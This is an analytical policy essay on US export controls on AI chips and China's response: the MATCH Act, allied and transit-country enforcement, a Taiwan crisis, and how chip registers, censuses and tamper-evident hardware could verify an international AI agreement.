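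China wanted its own chip industry long before the main US export controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and a 2015 plan aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in key components by 2025. The United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, then exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole in October 2022. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* describes Chinese policy as a "relentless steamroller" and argues that Beijing cares less about whether Washington can slow it down than about whether its own policies work.

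After seven years of state support, Chinese toolmakers had only 8% of their home market by 2021. Their share then nearly tripled in four years of tightening controls. This growth looks like an effect of the controls, but it could also be the delayed result of earlier spending, since a new tool takes years to develop and test.

A better test would compare tools that the controls cover with tools that China could still buy freely. Take some invented figures for the Chinese share of each:

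| | Before controls | After controls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Unrestricted tools | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

Chinese policy could explain the 10 points that both groups gained. The controls might explain the other

15 − 10 = 5 points.

This comparison works only if the two groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand. They probably hadn't, because Washington chose to restrict the tools that China would find hardest to copy. Lithography has the tightest controls and the least progress, but that reflects the difficulty of making the mirrors and lasers more than it reflects incentives. Comparing the same type of tool at different fabs would be fairer. If controls matter, SMIC's restricted fabs should have switched to Chinese etching machines faster than unrestricted fabs making similar chips.

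Beijing limited purchases of the H200 after the US relaxed its controls on the chip. If the controls were all that pushed China towards its own chips, Beijing would have had no need to hold buyers back. Its limits suggest that China would now pursue self-sufficiency even without the controls. The controls may have started that effort, as the theory would predict after ZTE, but lifting them now would not end it.

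Chinese policy most likely funded the country's toolmakers, while the controls brought them customers. Either explanation for their growth is consistent with the claim that controls slowed China down, because a country can make many more of its own etching machines and still make far too few AI chips. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that restrictions on tools had slowed China's progress in advanced chips but still had gaps. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) likewise reports that advanced production remains constrained while the domestic industry grows.

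### The allies' chokepoints

Farrell and Newman expected allies to pose the greatest danger to American power. Some allies already have hubs, while China has to build new ones.

| Country | What its firms control | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's EUV machines and most immersion DUV machines | About 20% of ASML's 2026 sales, which come from China |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron's tools and Nikon's immersion machines | More than 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in fiscal 2025 |
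| South Korea | 83% of HBM, through SK Hynix and Samsung | Large memory factories in China that need American tools |
| Taiwan | About 90% of leading-edge fabrication | Chinese customers, and possibly some of its protection |

The figure for Tokyo Electron comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. The article also cites a Nikkei analysis of trade from 2020 to 2025, when China imported more than $42 billion of chip tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands.

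The United States has already put pressure on South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix had standing permission to bring American tools into their Chinese factories until BIS withdrew it in 2025. BIS then approved shipments for 2026 only. Annual approval lets American officials ask for something in return every year.

The Netherlands is harder to pressure because American chip factories need ASML's machines. But ASML's EUV light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could block their supply. A serious dispute could halt production of new EUV machines, which gives both governments a strong reason to settle.

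### The MATCH Act

Congress wants to settle the matter by law. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, one of the three chip bills in the defence package, would make Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools as strict as American ones. Its main parts, as Tom's Hardware described an amended version in spring 2026, are:

- **A ban covering all of China.** No one could sell immersion DUV machines to any Chinese buyer. An earlier version also banned cryogenic etching tools, which etch at very low temperatures.
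- **Five named companies.** BIS would presume that it should refuse licences to supply SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, including their subsidiaries. This would cover spare parts and repairs as well as new tools.
- **A deadline for allies.** The administration would have 150 days to negotiate matching controls. If it failed, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign toolmakers.

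Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, writes that the Senate's bill would allow an extension of up to 90 days. If the president signed the act on 20 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and could be extended to as late as 17 August.

Repairs matter most, because immersion machines already in China can print chips for years if someone maintains them. American toolmakers can't service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China’s Chipmaking Industry* reported a congressional investigation's finding that non-American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies rose by nearly 50% from 2022 to 2024. American toolmakers therefore have a commercial reason to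 want their foreign competitors to follow the same rules.

Congressional negotiators have softened the provision on repairs. Eastland reports that toolmakers would need a US licence to service restricted machines, whereas earlier text would have banned servicing outright. How much this helps ASML depends on how many licences BIS grants, since refusing nearly every application would have the same effect as a ban.

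The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing in November 2026 that he was focused on making sure it didn't pass. The next day, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion.

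ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the act would speed up China's work on competing machines. He has an obvious interest, but the same mechanism helped Chinese etching companies. But China is already trying hard to build lithography machines and has made little progress, and a ban would limit how many AI chips SMIC can make in the meantime. The choice is partly between slowing China over the next few years and keeping it dependent on foreign machines for longer.

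ChinaTalk stresses that no future president acting alone could relax these controls. That would reassure allies who fear that Washington will make them give up Chinese customers and then reverse its policy, as it did on the H20 and H200. But it would leave American diplomats with less to offer in negotiations.

### Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore

Countries on the route to China have to decide how much American law to enforce on their own territory.

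Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply either one. Taiwanese prosecutors can therefore act without waiting for the United States, and their case against nine alleged server smugglers suggests they are willing to.

In July 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for exporting, transshipping or passing on advanced American AI chips. Anyone doing so must notify the government at least 30 days in advance. Notices from companies that comply could help fill a sales register. But smugglers are more likely to declare servers containing the chips as something else, so enforcement depends on customs officers physically inspecting shipments.

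Singapore doesn't directly enforce other countries' export controls, but in early 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines. The case involved about $390 million of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Fraud law is useful because a prosecutor needs to prove only that the buyer lied, not where the servers ended up, but it doesn't help if the supplier never asked who would use them.

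Singapore also shows why a register should record where chips go as well as who pays. Nvidia's accounts for the fiscal year ending in January 2025 attributed 18% of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but less than 2% to products shipped there. Many companies handle their invoices in Singapore.

These governments have reasons to cooperate, since the November 2026 rule lets the United States decide which chips reach their data centres. They also have reasons to hesitate. A Malaysian bank that rents GPUs may not want its cloud company to tell a US agency the bank's name and who owns it. A government that trains its own AI models on Nvidia chips might not want to share its usage data.

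After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much American agencies collected through internet companies, President Obama issued a directive to reassure allies about their citizens' data. Chip tracking could start with firmer limits than that directive set. A host country could run the landmark servers used to check chips' locations, keep its companies' customer records and tell BIS only which chips had failed a check. BIS would have to trust the host country's reports, so it would probably want the right to inspect a sample.

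### China's own chokepoint

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many of the machines that make chips. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them and the magnets that contain them. Foreign buyers had to say who would use the materials and for what. Some complained that officials also wanted production details and confidential customer lists. Licensing therefore gives China's commerce ministry information about foreign companies, the same panopticon effect described earlier for BIS.

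In October 2025 China announced its own version of the US foreign direct product rule. A company anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. For an EUV machine costing $150 million, the threshold would be $150,000 of rare earths. China would decide case by case whether to grant licences for uses in chips at 14nm or below and in the equipment for making them.

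The threat worked quickly. Later that month China agreed to suspend its new mineral controls for a year, while the United States cut tariffs and delayed some restrictions on Chinese companies' subsidiaries, according to a timeline by MERICS, a Berlin research institute. The suspension left the April licences in place. Farrell and Newman had predicted that targets would use network effects against stronger states.

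China used another chokepoint in ordinary car chips. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China stopped exports from the Guangdong factory that packages most of Nexperia's chips. Several carmakers ran short of them within weeks. The chips are cheap and simple, but carmakers couldn't replace them quickly.

Japan's experience with rare earths suggests how long it can take to reduce dependence on a foreign supplier. After China withheld rare earths during a 2010 dispute over islands, Japan invested in an Australian mining company, built up stocks and found ways to use less. More than a decade later, it still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. Japan was rich and had friendly suppliers, and producing rare earths requires far less specialised equipment than EUV lithography does. The estimate of a decade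 for China to produce advanced chips therefore doesn't look pessimistic.

### A crisis over Taiwan

American control over AI chips depends heavily on Taiwan, which China claims. A blockade could stop production without damaging any factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates much of its electricity. TSMC's Arizona plant would not make up for the lost production while its dies still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging.

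At the rates of late 2025, a year without Taiwanese production would cost the four big American designers about

3.78 million × 4 ≈ 15 million H100-equivalents.

Huawei would add about 470,000 over the same year if its own production continued. The United States and its allies would still have far more computing power, but their lead would stop growing. Existing chips would also wear out. If 5% failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 86% would be left after three years.

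Export licences would lose most of their effect, because the US government would have no new chips to offer or withhold. Every existing GPU would become more valuable, and smuggling more profitable. Location checks would matter more than sales records. A regulator would also need copies of those records outside Taiwan, or it could lose the packaging totals when it most wanted to know how many chips existed.

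China could not simply take over TSMC's fabs and run them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely after an invasion. Even without a remote shutdown, the machines would eventually stop for lack of parts and maintenance.

Many Taiwanese hope that the world's dependence on TSMC protects them, an idea they call the silicon shield. That dependence gives allies a reason to defend the fabs and China a reason not to destroy factories it buys from. Export controls weaken China's reason, because it has less to lose if production stops on AI chips it can't legally buy. A war would still deprive China of many other Taiwanese chips, and Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that it would cost the world about $10 trillion. Beijing's decision on whether to attack would surely depend on much more than chips.

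Moving production to Arizona reduces the harm a crisis over Taiwan would do, but it also reduces what the United States would lose by staying out of one. Taiwan's government therefore wants TSMC to keep its newest processes at home. American officials want those processes moved to the United States, partly so that a regulator in Washington could still count on new chips and their records if Taiwan were cut off.

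## Could supplier records support an international agreement on AI?

When BIS doubts a supplier's records, it can demand the originals and prosecute anyone who faked them. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would be harder to check, because each government would depend on reports from companies under the other's control, and either government might want its own companies to lie. The United States would have to trust Huawei and SMIC to report their output accurately, and China would have to trust Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

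An agreement would also have to cover chips that American rules and sales records miss. The Chip Security Act leaves out chips that stay in the United States, which are the ones China would most want to count. The United States would want to count Huawei's Ascend chips, which don't appear in any American company's sales records.

Records from other countries could help expose a false total. SMIC prints Ascend dies on ASML's machines, so Dutch service records could help the United States estimate how many dies SMIC can make. China could compare Nvidia's reported output with South Korean sales of HBM. These checks will weaken as China makes more of its own tools and memory.

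Taiwan is an awkward case because TSMC has the best count of the dies it makes for American designers, and Beijing doesn't recognise Taiwan's government. That doesn't necessarily rule out inspections, since the IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades even though Taiwan isn't a member.

### Registering chips and data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how two governments could check each other's compliance. It assumes that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection.

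Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would combine a register of chips' owners and locations, like those proposed for export controls, with government declarations of every data centre that houses AI chips and how many it holds. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips at the declared sites. If someone could move chips between visits, the sites would also need cameras and guarded exits.

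Scher and Thiergart put more trust in tracking chips than in searching for undeclared buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, but fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. They rate the main measures as follows:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips' owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips and checking their identities | High | Under 1 year |
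| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances and exits | High | Under 2 years |
| Ping-based location checks | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1 to 5 years |

These ratings assume that governments want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the September 11 attacks. Pings take longer than they would for export controls because a government is much more likely than a smuggler to be able to extract a chip's secret key.

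An agreement also needs a minimum size for the data centres it covers. Scher and Thiergart suggest it could leave out sites with few AI chips, but warn that a government might link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each for one large training run. A 2025 proposal by Scher and other colleagues sets a much lower limit. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), it would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or two ordinary eight-GPU servers.

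Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether anyone used them for a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart would have operators account for their chips' time until too few unexplained hours remained for such a run. At the speed assumed earlier, about 40% of peak, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3,600) ≈ 7 million H100-hours.

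A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its operator would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out a hidden run. Over a year it has 876 million, and the operator would have to account for more than 99%. An operator willing to spread a run over a long period could therefore hide it in a small part of a large data centre.

One way to check an operator's account is to rerun some of its jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. But no such data centre exists, and the operator would have to hand over code and model weights, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

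Restricting the connections between chips would reveal much less. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Each group could still run a finished model to answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data quickly enough to train a large one together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The main drawback is that the limits might block legitimate uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video.

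### A census of existing chips

A register that covered only new chips would leave out the millions already in use. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) therefore propose a census that would start from chip makers' records and any registers governments already had. The threshold for including data centre chips could be low, because listing a chip costs little and makes it easier to inspect later.

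Aarne and Petrie expect most of the chips to be fairly easy to find in the census. A small number of multinational companies own the vast majority of them, house them in a limited number of large data centres, and already have to keep records for export controls.

Sellers' records may describe the chips owned by Google or Amazon well, but they are less reliable for China. If smugglers brought in about a third of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI estimates, the records give the wrong owner or country for that third. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so their owners could probably declare them without getting into trouble there. But they would worry that American investigators would use the declarations to find their suppliers. An American promise not to do this would probably add more chips to an international census than searching for them would.

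Even a thorough census could not prove that a government had no secret data centres. Aarne and Petrie point out that governments may be able to make companies falsify their records. Suppose that SMIC made enough dies for 100,000 chips and Beijing told it to report enough for 90,000. Comparing its records with those of the packager and Huawei could expose the lie if SMIC were the only one misreporting. But if Beijing gave all three the same instruction, their records would agree and the other 10,000 chips would go undetected.

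Aarne and Petrie think that a census could reduce the uncounted computing power to about the level of other minor sources, such as gaming cards. Whether that is enough depends on what the agreement bans. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a census that found 99% of them would miss 220,000. If one government held all the missing chips, it could complete a large training run quickly:

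| Missing H100-equivalents | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 220,000 | 32 hours | 13 days |

In practice, many of the missing chips would belong to unrelated small owners. A large secret stock would also be hard to power without being noticed, since 50,000 H100s draw about 64 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think searches for hidden data centres may work above about that size. The hardest case to detect is a government with 10,000 or 20,000 chips spread over several ordinary-looking buildings.

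### Chips with built-in guarantees

Aarne and Petrie propose that hardware eventually do much of the checking. They describe a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, which puts a second, simpler processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. This guarantee processor monitors what the AI chip does. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device disables itself.

Governments could use flexHEGs in two ways. In the milder version, owners could run whatever they liked, but other governments could ask for proof that, for example, a group of chips had not trained a model above the agreed limit. An owner who refused would face a penalty outside the device, such as sanctions. In the stricter version, the device would prevent its own use in a banned run.

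Both versions depend on a guarantee processor that rival countries trust. China would be unlikely to accept one that Nvidia had designed alone, given its accusations about the H20. The two countries could review an existing design or develop a new one together, with each side justifying every choice to the other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor and put both into every device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so a country would gain little from putting a back door in its own. Using two processors would raise the cost, perhaps from 5% of a chip's price to 10%.

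International inspectors would also have to watch the factories, because a government could sabotage a sound design during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they test one finished device in every 1,000 very thoroughly. If a government had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of testing at least one would be

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

For 100 compromised devices it would be only about 10%. That might be acceptable for a limit on training, since a large run needs thousands of chips. It is less reassuring if the aim is to stop anyone from copying a dangerous model, because a single compromised device could leak the weights.

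No internationally trusted flexHEG exists yet. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version to attach to existing AI chips would take one or two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and fit. The chips would have to be found before they could be fitted, so the register and census would have to come first. Aarne and Petrie say that a flexHEG system could do without a register only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if there were no large stock of ordinary chips to use instead. They consider this very unlikely at first.

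### Training spread over many sites

Developers can now train a model at many small sites connected by the internet. Each site trains its own copy for a while, and the sites then combine their changes. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated how far a developer could get if no site exceeded the proposed limit of 16 H100s and the sites had ordinary 100-megabit connections:

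| Size of training run (operations) | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 34 | $31 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The developer would have up to about two years for each run. At 10<sup>25</sup> operations, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place. The model would also be worse. Rahman estimates that a central cluster could match the quality of the largest run in the table with about a fifth of the computation. The larger results are extrapolations, since the biggest published run with these methods used about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

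A register of individual chips might therefore catch a determined developer that a register of large clusters would miss. The 34 sites need 544 GPUs in total, and a single buyer of that many would be easy to spot. To avoid detection, the developer would have to use front companies or find chips that the register didn't cover.

Many older chips still in use can't verify their location, and developers can mix different types of chip in one training run. A company could therefore train mostly on registered chips and add enough unregistered ones to exceed the limit without the regulator knowing. Rahman expects this to remain possible for as long as the older chips are useful.

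Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, is especially useful for evasion because it has a lot of memory for its speed. A site with 50 of them stays just below the limit but has more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, so it can train a larger model. Rahman would therefore also require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. This extra rule would raise the cost of a secret run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations by about half.

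Rahman rates a chip register with location verification as highly effective against companies but only moderately effective against governments. Rahman also rates rewards for informers as highly effective against companies, because someone has to install and maintain the sites. Rahman rates them low against a foreign government, since the United States can't easily protect a technician in China who reports a secret project.

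Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because a developer with expensive GPUs can easily pay for a better connection. But the simulation gives some support to restricting cables at declared data centres, where inspectors could control the connection. When each site had only 10 megabits per second, the hardware for 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million.

### The US–China dialogue

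The U.S. and Chinese governments had already held one round of AI talks (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. At the end of the visit, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official summaries, which are almost the same except that the White House's refers to "Super Intelligence".

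Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

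Chip accounting does not seem to have been on the agenda. The two September summaries, Bessent's list and the press accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention it, though officials may have raised it in private. Chips came up only as something the United States could withhold. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it no chips at all.

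The biggest political obstacle to sharing chip records is probably that they can also be used to enforce export controls. If China declared its chips, Washington would learn how well its controls were working and which gaps to close. In return, American companies would have to let Chinese or international inspectors into data centres in Texas. Bessent, meanwhile, describes the American lead in AI as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither government has much reason to accept such an exchange while it thinks it can win the AI race.

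Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that for the incident channel, each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on.

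Chip accounting could begin in the same way, with each country counting the chips on its own territory. The governments could then exchange annual totals, without naming owners or addresses, and compare them with their own intelligence estimates. A government could easily misreport its total, but a large misstatement would be risky because the government wouldn't know how much the other side already knew.

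Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when tariffs are likely to take up much of their time. A serious AI accident could make both governments more willing to accept inspections. They would then need a count of existing chips quickly, which would take much longer if neither had already started counting the chips within its borders.
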